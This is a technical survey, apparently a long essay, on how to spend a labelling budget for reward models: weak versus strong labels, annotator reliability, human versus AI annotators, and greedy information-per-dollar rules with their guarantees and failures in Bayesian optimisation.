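The evidence on whether a panel is worth paying for is mixed. Kohli's best single model matched or beat the panel on every dataset, though finding out which model is best takes trusted labels. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI models to label products for online shops, a panel of 21 judges was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, yet it beat every judge in it. Judges from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, against 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Kohli found almost no such difference, and the three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel came from different developers. I am inclined to read both studies as support for paying for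 a second judge but not a tenth.

Buying labels on new questions avoids this redundancy only if the errors in those labels are unrelated. If a cheap annotator always prefers the longer answer, its mistakes follow a pattern that a reward model can learn. With enough labels, the reward model predicts the annotator very well and gets the same pairs wrong as the annotator does.

### An experiment with two grades of label

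The best-known test of this trade-off is *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024), which spent a budget on two grades of label for yes/no versions of standard language tasks, such as science questions and reading comprehension. Strong labels were the datasets' own answers, at $1 each, and weak labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small language model, at $0.10 each, so the experiment needed no new human labelling. The prices are notional, and Mallen and Belrose had in mind problems where a good label costs far more than a real dollar. The $0.10 is also a marginal price, which excludes the 8,000 correct labels used to train the weak model.

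They then trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on the weak labels and afterwards on the strong ones, and varied the split. Averaged over five tasks, the best split depended on the budget:

- up to $64, all the money should go on weak labels;
- at around $256 to $512, a mixture does best;
- from about $1,024, all of it should go on strong labels.

A fixed number of bits per dollar for each type of label can't explain this pattern, because the type with the higher ratio would be the better purchase at every budget. Mallen and Belrose explain it by what the next dollar adds. The first weak labels improve the model because they are right more often than not. Once there are enough of them for accuracy to level off, another dollar of weak labels adds less than a dollar of strong ones. A small budget buys too few strong labels to improve the model much, while a large budget buys enough of them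 for accuracy to level off at a higher point without any weak labels. A developer using information per dollar would have to recalculate the gain as labels came in, because relying on the early ratios would mean buying weak labels long after they had stopped helping.

The detailed results, averaged over three of the tasks, include a version that used uncertainty sampling to choose which examples got strong labels. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three training runs.

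| Budget | Accuracy, random selection | Weak share of labels | Accuracy, uncertainty sampling | Weak share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60 ± 3% | 100% | 60 ± 2% | 100% |
| $65 | 70 ± 2% | 100% | 70 ± 2% | 100% |
| $257 | 77 ± 2% | 90% | 79 ± 1% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82 ± 2% | 30% | 82 ± 2% | 90% |
| $4,097 | 87 ± 1% | 0% | 87 ± 1% | 0% |

With random selection, weak labels made up 30% of the labels in the best purchase at $1,025 but only about 4% of the spending, because they are a tenth of the price. That purchase therefore fits the third regime better than its share of weak labels suggests. At $257, weak labels made up 90% of the labels and roughly half the spending. The boundary also seems gradual, since at $1,025 the two versions reached the same accuracy with very different mixtures.

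Uncertainty sampling helped only at $257, and the two-point gain was within the error. It could not have helped at $65 or below, because the best purchase at those budgets included no strong labels to choose. The costs in the table exclude the search for uncertain examples and the pause for labelling between the two stages of training. Putting two weakly labelled examples in each prompt was cheaper and helped more, raising accuracy from 70% to 75% at $65.

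The price and quality of the weak labels changed the results as expected. Reaching 70% accuracy cost $17 when weak labels were one cent each and $65 when they were ten cents. At 50 cents, using only strong labels was best for budgets of $1,025 or more. When a larger Qwen model supplied the weak labels, they worked well enough alone that mixing them with strong labels mattered less.

Larger models needed fewer labels. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, 1,024 strong labels did not reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's existing ability, while 256 were enough to bring out most of Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted, so weak labels were not worth buying at any budget. Differences in how OpenAI trains and serves its models may partly explain this result. Yet the simple calculation favours the weak labels, which were 70% accurate and so provided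 1.2 bits per notional dollar, against at most 1 for the strong labels. The calculation is therefore a poor guide when the model can already answer the questions and needs only a few clean examples to show what the task is.

All these models are now old, and the tasks are much easier than the ones that call for expensive experts. Later work has mostly looked for ways to get more out of weak labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a weak model's internal activations whether each of its labels is correct, and kept only the labels rated most likely to be correct. On one general-knowledge test, a 13-billion-parameter student scored 73.8% without training, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9% on the selected weak labels and 81.2% on the same number of correct labels. Over eight such tests, the selected labels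 did as well as correct ones in five, better in one and worse in two. The network needs correct labels from a related dataset, and the comparison holds the number of labels fixed, not the cost.

Weak labels can also do harm. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), three weak models lowered their students' accuracy on some tasks, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. Among the remaining models, the similarity between a weak model and its student strongly predicted how much the student gained. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that requires no purchased labels. The model searches for a set of answers that are logically consistent and that it can predict from one another.

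### The case for buying more labels

A model can be more accurate than the labels it learns from if the errors are random. Suppose annotators flip the correct answer 30% of the time, whatever the pair. They then choose A 70% of the time when A is clearly better, and 30% of the time when B is. This understates the gap between the two answers but preserves their order, so a model with enough labels still learns which answers are better. No pair needs to be labelled twice, because the model averages out the errors across similar pairs.

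Two results support spreading a budget over many items. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) reports that when examples are cheap and annotations expensive, labelling many examples once beats labelling a few repeatedly, as long as the annotators' quality is above a threshold. Dorner and Hardt, in *Don't Label Twice*, prove a similar result for testing which of two classifiers is better: it is best to label as many items as possible, once each. However, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added controlled amounts of noise to the labels of handwritten digits and found that relabelling old examples became more important than adding new ones as the noise grew.

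When labels are nearly free, buying more of them can make up for a good deal of lost quality. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) compares classifiers trained on 1,497 human labels with classifiers trained on AI labels. With equal numbers of labels, the human-labelled classifiers scored 2.9 to 3.3 points higher on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. With 7.6 times as many AI labels, the gap shrank to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. The AI labelling cost less than $0.70 in total. At the $0.083 per comment that Hakimi and colleagues paid, the human labels would have cost about $124, over $120 more for the remaining gain of one or two points.

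More labels don't help if their errors are systematic. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked preference pairs to their training data, their reward model did not improve. After curation, about 290,000 pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Buying more labels at random also improves coverage. A developer who follows EIG may never buy labels in the blind spots that an ensemble's members share, such as the legal prompts in the last section, whereas random selection samples each kind of prompt in proportion to how common it is. If a kind makes up 0.5% of the pool, 100 random labels have a 61% chance of missing it, and 1,000 have less than a 1% chance.

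Random selection also keeps the sample representative. Suppose coding questions are a tenth of all prompts, and annotators prefer the longer answer on 40% of coding questions and 70% of other prompts. The overall rate is 67%. If a selection rule spends half the labels on coding, the rate among the purchased labels is 55%, so using them to estimate what users want would give the wrong answer. The developer can correct this by reweighting, but only if every pair had a known, non-zero chance of selection. Dong and colleagues' method meets that condition because it draws pairs at random with calculated probabilities, but a rule that always takes the highest-scoring pairs doesn't.

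Labels per dollar is also easier to calculate, because it requires only prices, while bits per dollar requires measuring each annotator's accuracy. If a cheap annotator gets 70 of 100 test questions right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%. The annotator could therefore provide anywhere from 0.35 to 2.6 bits per dollar, which could be less or more than the expert's 0.71. The test also needs 100 trusted answers, which cost $100 at the expert's rate.

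## Choosing the annotator and the kind of label

A developer who can get judgements from crowd workers, specialists and AI models has to choose who labels a pair as well as which pair to label. The form of the answer is also a choice, because the same annotator could pick the better response, rate how much better it is, or write out the correct answer. Information per dollar covers all three choices if the developer scores every combination and buys the one that maximises

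EIG(x, j, f) / c(x, j, f),

where x is the pair, j is the annotator, f is the form of the answer, and c is the price of that combination.

A developer has to choose the pair and the annotator together because the value of labelling a pair depends on who labels it. Suppose a crowd worker charges $0.50 per label and a lawyer $5, and that on a pair of legal answers the crowd worker is right 55% of the time and the lawyer 95%. By the formula in the last section, the crowd worker provides 0.014 bits per dollar and the lawyer 0.14. If both are right 85% of the time on a pair of recipes, the crowd worker provides ten times as much information per dollar as the lawyer. A developer who picked the most uncertain pairs first and then looked for the cheapest annotator would send the legal pair to the crowd worker and learn almost nothing from the label.

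Donmez and Carbonell (2008) proposed an early version of this rule in *Proactive Learning*. Active learning had usually assumed a single annotator who is always right, always answers, and charges nothing or the same amount every time. They dropped these assumptions and chose the example and the annotator together, to get the most value from a fixed budget. In their statistical survey, Liu and colleagues formulate the problem for preference data in almost the same way, as a search over pairs of comparison and annotator, but without a cost term. They also describe a method that selects prompts and annotators jointly to estimate the reward model's parameters as precisely as possible.

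### Modelling an annotator's reliability

To calculate the expected information gain (EIG) for a particular annotator, the developer needs a model of that annotator's mistakes. The usual approach adds one number to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(annotator j prefers A to B) = σ( β_j × (r(x, A) − r(x, B)) ).

The reliability β_j is zero for someone who chooses at random, and it grows as the person's choices follow the scores more closely. If A is one point better than B, an annotator with β = 1 chooses A 73% of the time, and one with β = 3 chooses it 95% of the time. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model sets β to 1 for everyone.

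An annotator's reliability, β, is hard to estimate because it always appears multiplied by the difference in the two responses' scores. Someone who chooses response A 73% of the time may be judging two similar responses carefully or two very different ones carelessly. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, get around this by having every annotator judge the same pair repeatedly. The difference in scores is then the same for everyone, so the logarithm of each annotator's odds of choosing the better response is proportional to β. For annotators who choose it 73% and 95% of the time, the logarithms are about 1 and 3, so the second annotator's β is about three times the first's.

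They tested this on two simulated annotators with reliabilities of 0.01 and 1, and report a mean squared error of 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is small enough to distinguish the two but too large for fine comparisons. Real annotators would be harder to measure. With 100 answers from the 95% annotator, the estimate could plausibly fall anywhere between 2 and 4, and the reward model would learn about only one pair from those answers. People also remember their first answer, so a developer would probably have to use many different pairs with similar, known differences in quality.

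A single reliability score per annotator also ignores specialisation. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let reliability depend on both the annotator and the pair being compared. They simulated four annotators with different specialities, who compared clips of a simulated agent balancing a pole or walking. Sending each pair to the annotator with the most relevant expertise, rather than to one chosen at random, raised the average final reward from 396 to 756 on balancing and from 259 to 890 on walking. Each average covers five runs, and the balancing scores varied so much between runs that the two methods' ranges overlap. The algorithm was also given each annotator's expertise, which it would not have with real people, and every annotator cost the same.

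Another difficulty with their model is that some pairs fall outside everyone's expertise. If one response is mostly about tax law and the other is mostly about accounting software, neither a lawyer nor a programmer may be able to compare them well. A developer can avoid such pairs by comparing similar responses, but comparing very similar responses may provide little information. On the balancing task, choosing pairs for similarity alone lowered the reward from 756 to 580, while combining similarity with disagreement between the reward models raised it to 794.

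### When a less reliable annotator is more informative

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that when two annotators charge the same, the less reliable one can be the better hire. Someone who never makes mistakes will choose A over B whether A is slightly better or much better, so their choices don't show how much better A is. A less reliable annotator will sometimes choose B when A and B are close but rarely when they are far apart, so the rate of mistakes gives information about the size of the difference.

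The effect is easy to calculate with an ensemble. We can compare the split pair from earlier with a pair on which every member scores A higher, half of them by 0.5 points and half by 3.

| What the members disagree about | EIG, annotator with β = 1 | EIG, annotator with β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| which response is better (2.2 points either way) | 0.53 bits | 1.00 bits |
| how much better A is (0.5 or 3 points) | 0.13 bits | 0.003 bits |

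For the split pair, the near-perfect annotator is worth up to 1.9 times the ordinary one's price. For the other pair, the ordinary annotator provides about 40 times as much information as the near-perfect one, and would be the better purchase even at a much higher price.

Barnett and colleagues found the same pattern for beliefs that follow a bell curve. The more reliable annotator is more informative when the learner is very unsure or thinks either response is equally likely to be better, while the less reliable one is more informative when the learner is fairly sure which response is better and by how much. They then simulated a restaurant recommender learning three preferences from 21 annotators, with reliabilities from 0 to 4. For each of 100 questions, their method picked the annotator whose answer would most reduce the learner's expected error. It did better than always asking the most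 reliable annotator, and it tended to choose less reliable annotators as the learner became more certain. With one of their two measures of error, the method is identical to maximising EIG about the preferences, without dividing by cost.

For a reward model, the size of a difference can matter as much as its direction. Freedman and colleagues describe a system that recommends conferences to a student, who values applied papers at 8, benchmark papers at 5 and theory papers at 1. One conference has 80% applied papers and 20% theory papers, so its average paper is worth 6.6. Another has 20% applied papers and 80% benchmark papers, so its average is 5.6. If applied papers were worth 6 instead of 8, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, making the second conference the better recommendation. A judge who made no mistakes would rank the three types of paper in the same order in both cases, so their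 choices between types could not show which conference to recommend.

The result depends on people making mistakes in the way the formula assumes. Mistakes caused by misreading the question provide no information about the size of the difference in quality. Barnett and colleagues also gave their method the annotators' true reliabilities. A developer who has only estimates could confuse an annotator's carelessness with a small difference in quality, and deliberately hiring less reliable people would be a risky way to measure that difference.

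### Active teacher selection

Freedman and colleagues go further by making the system choose between paying an annotator and acting on what it already knows. They call their framework the hidden utility bandit. A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options, called arms, that give random rewards, like slot machines. Here, pulling an arm produces an item, and the system sees the item but not its value to the user. At each step, the system either pulls an arm or pays an annotator to compare two items, and it can use the answer to learn which arm is worth pulling. The annotators all share the same values but differ in reliability and price.

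Active teacher selection tracks how plausible each possible set of values is and simulates sequences of future choices to select its next action. It subtracts the price of a question from the reward instead of dividing by it. Subtraction requires an exchange rate between dollars and the value of good outcomes, which a ratio does not, but it lets the system stop asking when it estimates that no question is worth its price.

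On 20 simulated versions of the conference task, the method earned more and learned the values more accurately than systems that asked questions for a fixed period and then acted on the answers. Some of this advantage comes from a weak comparison, because the fixed-period systems could consult only the middle one of three annotators, whose reliability was 0.01. On applied and theory papers, the two types furthest apart in value in the example, that annotator would choose correctly 52% of the time. Questions were free in this test, except that asking one meant missing a chance to recommend a conference. In a separate test that charged for questions, the method asked fewer as they became more expensive, and took longer to find the best conference.

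The main case study simulates a COVID-19 vaccine trial. The arms are two vaccines and no vaccine, and the annotators are three ways of testing for infection: a symptom survey at $1.20, an antigen test at $42 and a PCR test at $62. Active teacher selection identified the better vaccine with little testing. The fixed-period systems also identified it but spent too much on tests. A system that chose arms at random and never tested earned slightly more during the trial but did not learn which vaccine worked better.

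The prices of the tests probably had little influence on which one to use. Freedman and colleagues say they multiplied dollar costs by 0.05 to convert them into reward, but the figures in their table correspond to 0.005, which puts a PCR test at 0.31 points. Each test also takes up a step in which the system could have treated a patient, worth between 5 and 7.5 points. If a step is worth 6 points, using a PCR test gives up only 5% more reward in total than using a survey. On the two symptoms closest in value, the survey would be right 71% of the time and the PCR test more than 99% of the time, so the PCR test provides about seven times as much information. If only dollars are counted, the survey is the better choice, with 0.11 bits per dollar compared with 0.02 for the PCR test. Similarly, if a developer's training stops while labels are on order, a large loss from waiting could make the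 most informative annotator a better purchase.

The method would need changes before it could be used to train a language model, because it relies on a table of every possible set of values. Such a table is feasible for three types of paper but not for a reward model with billions of parameters. Freedman and colleagues suggest replacing it with an ensemble or a similar approximation, but they did not test one. They also warn that estimated reliability could reflect seniority, education or culture. If most annotators favour patient A in the kidney example and one person consistently favours B, a model in which all annotators share the same values can only treat that person as unreliable. The rule would then select that person less often, which would make the problem of contested pairs worse.

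### Dividing pairs between people and AI models

Price differs most between human and AI labels, so applying the rule directly almost always means starting with an AI label. An AI label that costs one cent and is right 92% of the time provides about 60 bits per dollar, while a human label that costs $1.30 and is right 85% of the time provides 0.3. A developer following these ratios would have an AI model label every pair and pay people only for second opinions.

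Adding a human label to the AI model's label provides more information on the kinds of pairs where the model is less accurate. If their errors are independent, the human label adds 0.12 bits where the model is 92% accurate and 0.33 bits where it is 70% accurate. The human budget should therefore go to the pairs on which the model is least reliable, provided that people are still reliable there. This calculation probably undervalues human labels. If the model has a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, a few hundred human labels could reveal it and help correct the labels on thousands of other pairs.

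In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) choose between human and AI labels by predicting reward-model performance instead of calculating bits. They trained reward models on different mixtures of labels from MultiPref, a dataset whose pairs have both kinds. They then trained a second model to predict a mixture's benchmark score from the kinds of pairs that went to people, and their router picked the mixture with the highest predicted score. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the chosen mixtures scored 7 to 13% higher than human or AI labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Because the router selects mixtures by predicted performance, it can account for systematic errors that the simple calculation of bits misses. Training the router requires a dataset with both kinds of label, but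 its advantage carried over to datasets it had not seen.

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had an AI model label all the pairs. A reward model trained on those labels helped to find the labels that were probably wrong, and people corrected them over several rounds. On two preference datasets, this matched fully human labelling with 6 to 7% of the human annotation effort. If the human price per pair stayed the same, the saving in dollars would be similar, because AI labels cost so little. However, people receive the difficult pairs, which may well take longer to judge.

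### Choosing what to ask

In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong and colleagues choose between true labels and cheaper comparisons by minimising the variance of the final estimate instead of maximising information gain. Under their condition, if a true label provides six times as much information about the estimate as a comparison, the best mixture includes some comparisons when a true label costs more than six times as much.

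Unlike a simple ratio rule, their method never spends the whole budget on comparisons, because the variance grows without limit as the share of true labels approaches zero. It calculates the best proportions for the whole budget in advance, and a developer can also let them vary by item.

In tests on simulated regression data and on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness, the method gave noticeably narrower confidence intervals than spending everything on true labels, and the intervals contained the right answer about as often. Letting the proportions vary between items narrowed the intervals further, but only slightly in the simulation, which suggests that choosing the right kinds of label mattered more than choosing the right items.

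The politeness experiment is a favourable test for comparisons. The researchers calculated which of two AI-generated scores was closer to the human rating instead of asking annotators to judge, so every comparison was correct. The method also planned its purchases using 1,000 requests with true labels that did not count towards the budget. In the main result, a true label cost 100 times as much as a comparison, so the planning labels would have cost as much as 100,000 comparisons. A regression estimate also has far fewer unknowns than a reward model. The method may be more useful for evaluating language models than for training them, since an evaluation often needs only one average score.

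*QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) explicitly divides benefit by cost. It presents a system for choosing between designs that trade off several goals, such as price and weight, for a person whose priorities are unknown. The system can spend 5 units to evaluate a design, 1 unit to ask which of two designs the person prefers, or 1.15 units to ask for an adjustment, such as how much cheaper the heavier design would have to be for the person to like both equally. The 15% premium comes from an experiment with 83 roofing professionals. At each step, the system takes the action with the highest ratio of estimated benefit to cost.

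An adjustment question is therefore a better buy than a comparison when it provides at least 1.15 times as much information. When Burnat raised the price of adjustments from one to three times that of comparisons, the share of questions that were adjustments fell from 23% to 10%, as the rule implies. The rule is less sound for choosing between questions and evaluations, because QUIVER measures their benefits in different units. It measures the benefit of a question by the reduction in uncertainty about the person's priorities, and the benefit of an evaluation by the expected improvement in the chosen design. Scoring designs out of 100 instead of 10 could therefore change which action has the higher ratio of benefit to price.

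The experiments used simulated people and standard test problems. On the hardest problem, QUIVER's final choice fell short of the best design by 2.82 points on average, compared with 3.77 when the system only evaluated designs. This is the 25% improvement reported in the abstract, but it rests on five runs, and QUIVER's standard deviation was 1.4. Versions that asked only for comparisons or only for adjustments had the same average results to two decimal places on both of the harder problems. They also spent most of their budget on questions, while QUIVER spent about 92% on evaluations, so its advantage may come from asking fewer questions rather than from asking the right kind. The results table leaves out two other baselines, a fixed schedule and random choice, that also mixed questions with evaluations. The share of adjustments on the easiest problem is 20% in the main results and 62%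 in a later experiment, and Burnat does not explain the difference.

Burnat suggests that RLHF could use richer questions late in training, when the model has to distinguish between good responses, but did not test this on a language model. The closest equivalent of an adjustment would be a rating of how much better the preferred response is. On the pair where the ensemble disagrees only about the size of A's lead, a near-perfect annotator's choice provides 0.003 bits. If the same annotator could tell a 0.5-point lead from a 3-point one 80% of the time, a rating would provide 0.28 bits, about twice as much as a choice by the less reliable annotator. Ratings would therefore be a cheaper way to learn the size of a difference than the less reliable annotator's choices, as long as a rating costs less than about twice as much as one of those choices.

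## When dividing information by cost is the right rule

Suppose a developer knows exactly how much information each label would provide and what it would cost. Under the ratio rule, the developer buys the label with the most bits per dollar, recalculates the gains, and repeats until the money runs out. If the bits from different labels added up and the developer could buy any fraction of a label, no other purchase would be better, because moving a dollar to a different label would not buy more bits. Real labels provide overlapping information and come only in whole units. Either fact can make the rule fall short of the best purchase, and we can work out by how much.

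### Diminishing returns

Let F(S) be the information about θ that a set of labels S provides. F is submodular if a label never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. For any sets A ⊆ B and any label x outside B,

F(A ∪ {x}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {x}) − F(B).

Each additional label on the split pair, where half the ensemble gives response A a 90% chance of winning and the other half gives it 10%, adds less information than the one before. The first label provides 0.53 bits, the second adds 0.21, and the third adds 0.12 on average.

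Information gain is submodular if θ accounts for everything that different labels have in common. The gain from a label y, for a developer who already has the labels in S, is then

H[y | y_S] − H[y | θ].

The second term, the label noise, stays the same whatever the developer has already bought, because earlier labels can't improve a prediction made with full knowledge of θ. The first term can only fall as S grows, because on average more data makes a label more predictable. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), a paper on teaching robots, explicitly states the assumption that each answer depends only on the current question and the person's values.

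The assumption fails if labels share a cause outside θ. Suppose a new annotator never makes careless mistakes but has a 50% chance of having misread the instructions, in which case they always pick the worse response. Alone, their label on an unsettled pair gives no information about which response is better, and neither does their answer to a test question the developer has already settled. Together the two give 1 bit, because the test answer shows whether the annotator misread the instructions. A developer who scores purchases one at a time would score both at zero and buy neither.

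Including the annotator's possible misreading in θ makes the gain submodular again, but the developer then also pays for information about annotators. Expected predictive information gain (EPIG), which measures information about the label of a target pair, can also fail to be submodular, because labels that are independent given all the parameters may still depend on each other given only the target label.

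### What diminishing returns guarantee

Submodularity limits how much a developer can lose by choosing one label at a time. Suppose the best set of labels for a budget B provides F* bits, and the labels bought so far provide F(S). Buying the entire best set as well would add at least F* − F(S) bits and cost at most B. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each of its labels separately sum to at least that many bits. At least one of those labels must then provide at least (F* − F(S)) / B bits per dollar, and the ratio rule picks a label at least as good.

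With a budget of $100, each $1 label therefore closes at least 1% of the remaining gap. After 100 labels, at most 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the original gap remains, so the developer has at least 63% of the best total. The general lower bound is 1 − 1/e.

The shortfall comes from early purchases that overlap with several later ones. Suppose a developer has $2 and can choose from three labels that cost $1 each. One provides 0.55 bits about coding answers, and another 0.55 bits about legal answers. The third provides 0.6 bits, of which 0.3 duplicate the coding label and 0.3 duplicate the legal one. A developer following the ratio rule buys the third label first, so either of the others then adds only 0.25 bits, for a total of 0.85. Buying the coding and legal labels would have provided 1.1 bits.

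*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives a version of this guarantee for robots that learn people's preferences by asking them to compare options, where every question costs the same. A robot that asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best plan gets at least 1 − ε of that plan's information. Asking about 2.3 times as many questions is enough for 90% of the information, and about three times as many is enough for 95%.

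The 2020 paper, which shares several authors with the earlier one, no longer claims the guarantee, because information gain is "only submodular, but not adaptive submodular". The guarantee holds for a list of questions chosen before any answers arrive. For it to hold when a developer chooses each question in response to earlier answers, returns would have to diminish after every possible answer. They don't on the split pair, because if a second label contradicts the first, the next one is worth 0.53 bits again. A developer who buys labels in batches therefore has the guarantee within each batch, provided the scores account for redundancy, but not for the whole project.

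### A $10 budget

The guarantee also assumes that the developer can spend the whole budget on the labels that the ratio rule favours. Suppose a developer with $10 can buy either a $1 label that yields 0.2 bits, of which only one is available, or a $10 expert review that yields 0.9 bits. Under the ratio rule, the developer buys the label, because it yields 0.20 bits per dollar and the review yields 0.09. The remaining $9 isn't enough for the review, so the developer gets only 22% of the 0.9 bits that the review would have yielded.

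The rule can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best result. For example, if the cheap label costs 10 cents and yields 0.01 bits, it still has a slightly higher ratio of information to cost than the review, and the developer gets about 1% of the best result.

The standard repair is to work out which basket of labels the ratio rule would buy, compare it with the most informative single purchase within the budget, and take whichever provides more bits. In the example, that is the review. The repaired rule always provides at least half of 63%, or about 32%, of the best total:

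- Let x be the first label that the ratio rule favours but the developer can't afford.
- The basket and x together cost more than the budget, so by the argument above they provide at least 63% of the best total.
- Returns diminish, so the basket's bits plus the bits from x alone come to at least as much.
- One of the two therefore provides at least half of that 63%, and x alone is within the budget.

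When bits simply add up, the basket and x together provide at least as many bits as the best selection within the budget, so the guaranteed share rises to one half. *Multi-Step Budgeted Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Evaluation Costs* (Astudillo, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) attributes this guarantee to the ratio rule alone, but the $10 example shows that the guarantee requires the repair.

Even the repaired rule can lose almost half of the best total. Suppose the budget is $10, one review costs $5.10 and yields 0.51 bits, and two others cost $5 and yield 0.49 bits each. The rule selects the first review, which leaves too little money for another, while the two cheaper reviews would have yielded 0.98 bits together. A more thorough repair, which tries every set of three labels as a starting point and completes each with the ratio rule, restores the 63% floor for overlapping labels. A pool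 of 10,000 labels contains about 167 billion such sets.

Developers buying ordinary comparisons seldom need either repair. The ratio rule goes wrong here by leaving money unspent, but always less than the price of the next label. If no label costs more than 1% of the budget, the developer loses at most 1% of the best total when bits add up, and is still guaranteed at least about 63% of it when labels overlap. Lambert describes a $500,000 contract as typical of smaller ones, and a $10 comparison is 0.002% of that budget.

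Fixed costs are more likely to cause problems. Suppose a developer with $1,000 can buy crowd labels that cost $1 and provide 0.2 bits each, or spend $200 recruiting specialists whose labels also cost $1 but provide 0.5 bits each. The first specialist label costs $201 and provides about 0.0025 bits per dollar, so a developer who compares one label at a time will never recruit specialists. If every label is on a new question and the labels' information doesn't overlap, the whole budget buys 200 bits from the crowd or 400 from the specialists. To see this, the developer has to evaluate the recruiting fee and all the specialist labels as one purchase.

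### Ratios in Bayesian optimisation

Engineers have a similar problem when each test is expensive and they are searching for the best design, such as the best settings for training a neural network. In Bayesian optimisation, a statistical model predicts how well untested designs will do, and a selection rule uses the predictions to choose the next test. A common rule scores each design by its expected improvement, the average amount by which testing it will beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero. When tests differ in price, the usual approach is to divide this score by cost.

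Astudillo and colleagues proved that the resulting rule can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy. Their construction is easier to follow with dollar amounts. Suppose an engineer has $110 and can choose between

- 110 tests that cost $1 each, with results that vary around the current best with a standard deviation of 0.01;
- one test that costs $110, with results that vary around the current best with a standard deviation of 1.

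When results follow a bell curve, the expected improvement from a test is 0.4 standard deviations. This works out to 0.0040 per dollar for a cheap test and 0.0036 for the expensive one, so the engineer runs a cheap test and can no longer afford the expensive one. On average, spending the whole budget on cheap tests improves on the starting point by at most 0.03, while the expensive test would have improved on it by 0.40. If the cheap tests were cheaper and proportionately less variable, their total improvement would be even closer to zero.

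Ignoring cost can be just as bad. If the cheap tests had a standard deviation of 0.99, a rule based on expected improvement alone would still choose the $110 test and gain 0.40 on average, whereas the best of 110 cheap tests would gain about 2.5.

Astudillo and colleagues blame the ratio rule's failure on how value accumulates. Only the best result counts in a search, so 110 small improvements don't add up to a large one. This explains why the cheap tests are worth so little, but the example also depends on the expensive test using up the entire budget, as the review does in the $10 example. With $120, the engineer would almost certainly get a slight improvement from one of the first ten cheap tests. The expected improvement from further cheap tests would then be low enough for the ratio rule to favour the expensive test while the engineer could still afford it.

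Their alternative plans several tests ahead and keeps track of the remaining budget. Planning four tests ahead compared well with simpler rules on eight problems, but the average time per decision ranged from 42 seconds to 7 minutes, depending on the problem. At the $1.75 an hour for a processor mentioned earlier, 7 minutes costs about 20 cents. That is affordable when choosing a $10 review, but not when choosing an AI label that costs a tenth of a cent. Planning with a reward model would require much more computation.

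**Cost cooling.** Lee, Perrone and colleagues (2020), in *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization*, tested the ratio rule on 20 problems that involved tuning standard machine-learning models. It did worse than plain expected improvement on nine of them. On one of these, the best settings were among the most expensive to test, so dividing by cost steered the search away from them. Their remedy is to divide by a power of the cost that shrinks as the money runs out:

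expected improvement / c^α,

where α is the share of the budget that remains after an initial round of tests. At the start α is 1, which gives the ratio rule, and by the end it is 0, which ignores cost. Lee and colleagues report that cooling usually beats at least one of those two rules but isn't guaranteed to beat both.

Cooling doesn't help in the $10 example, because the developer makes the first purchase while α is still 1. It can also waste money when bits add up. Suppose a developer can spend $100 on any mix of the $1 labels and $10 reviews, all on different questions. Under the ratio rule, the developer buys 100 labels and gets 20 bits. With cooling, the developer switches to reviews after spending $35 and gets only 13.4 bits.

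There is no general reason to favour expensive labels late in a labelling budget, because the goal isn't to find a single best label. A search for the best settings, by contrast, may have to end at an expensive one. When cheap labels lose value as they accumulate, as in Mallen and Belrose's experiment, recalculating their information gain already shifts spending towards expensive labels.

**The Gittins index.** Xie, Astudillo and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index*, take a different approach, based on a problem from economics. A person faces several closed boxes, each with an unknown reward and a price for opening it. They can open as many as they like but keep only the best reward they find. Weitzman solved the problem in 1979 by giving each box a fair value g, which satisfies

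expected improvement over g = cost of opening the box.

The best policy is to open the box with the highest fair value each time, and to stop once the best reward found is at least as high as every remaining fair value. Suppose box A costs $1 to open and has a 20% chance of containing $10, while box B costs $10 and has a 15% chance of containing $100. Box A has the better ratio of expected reward to cost, at $2 for $1 compared with $15 for $10. However, A's fair value is $5 and B's is about $33, so it is better to open B first. If B contains the $100, there is no need to open A. Starting with B earns $5.85 on average after costs, compared with $5.70 for starting with A.

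Bayesian optimisation is harder than this because each test changes the predictions for similar designs. Xie and colleagues recalculate the fair values after every test, but the resulting policy is no longer guaranteed to be the best. Their method usually did about as well as the ratio rule on simulated functions, and it did well on two of three applied problems. On the third, which involved a robot pushing objects, versions of expected improvement, including the ratio rule, did best.

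Weitzman's solution requires that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. This makes the boxes a poor model of labelling, because a preference label is useful mainly for changing predictions about pairs that nobody has labelled. The solution fits better when a developer has trained several candidate models, pays people to evaluate them, and will release only the best one. It also fits better when a developer buys labels to improve a single decision.

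### Subtracting cost from information

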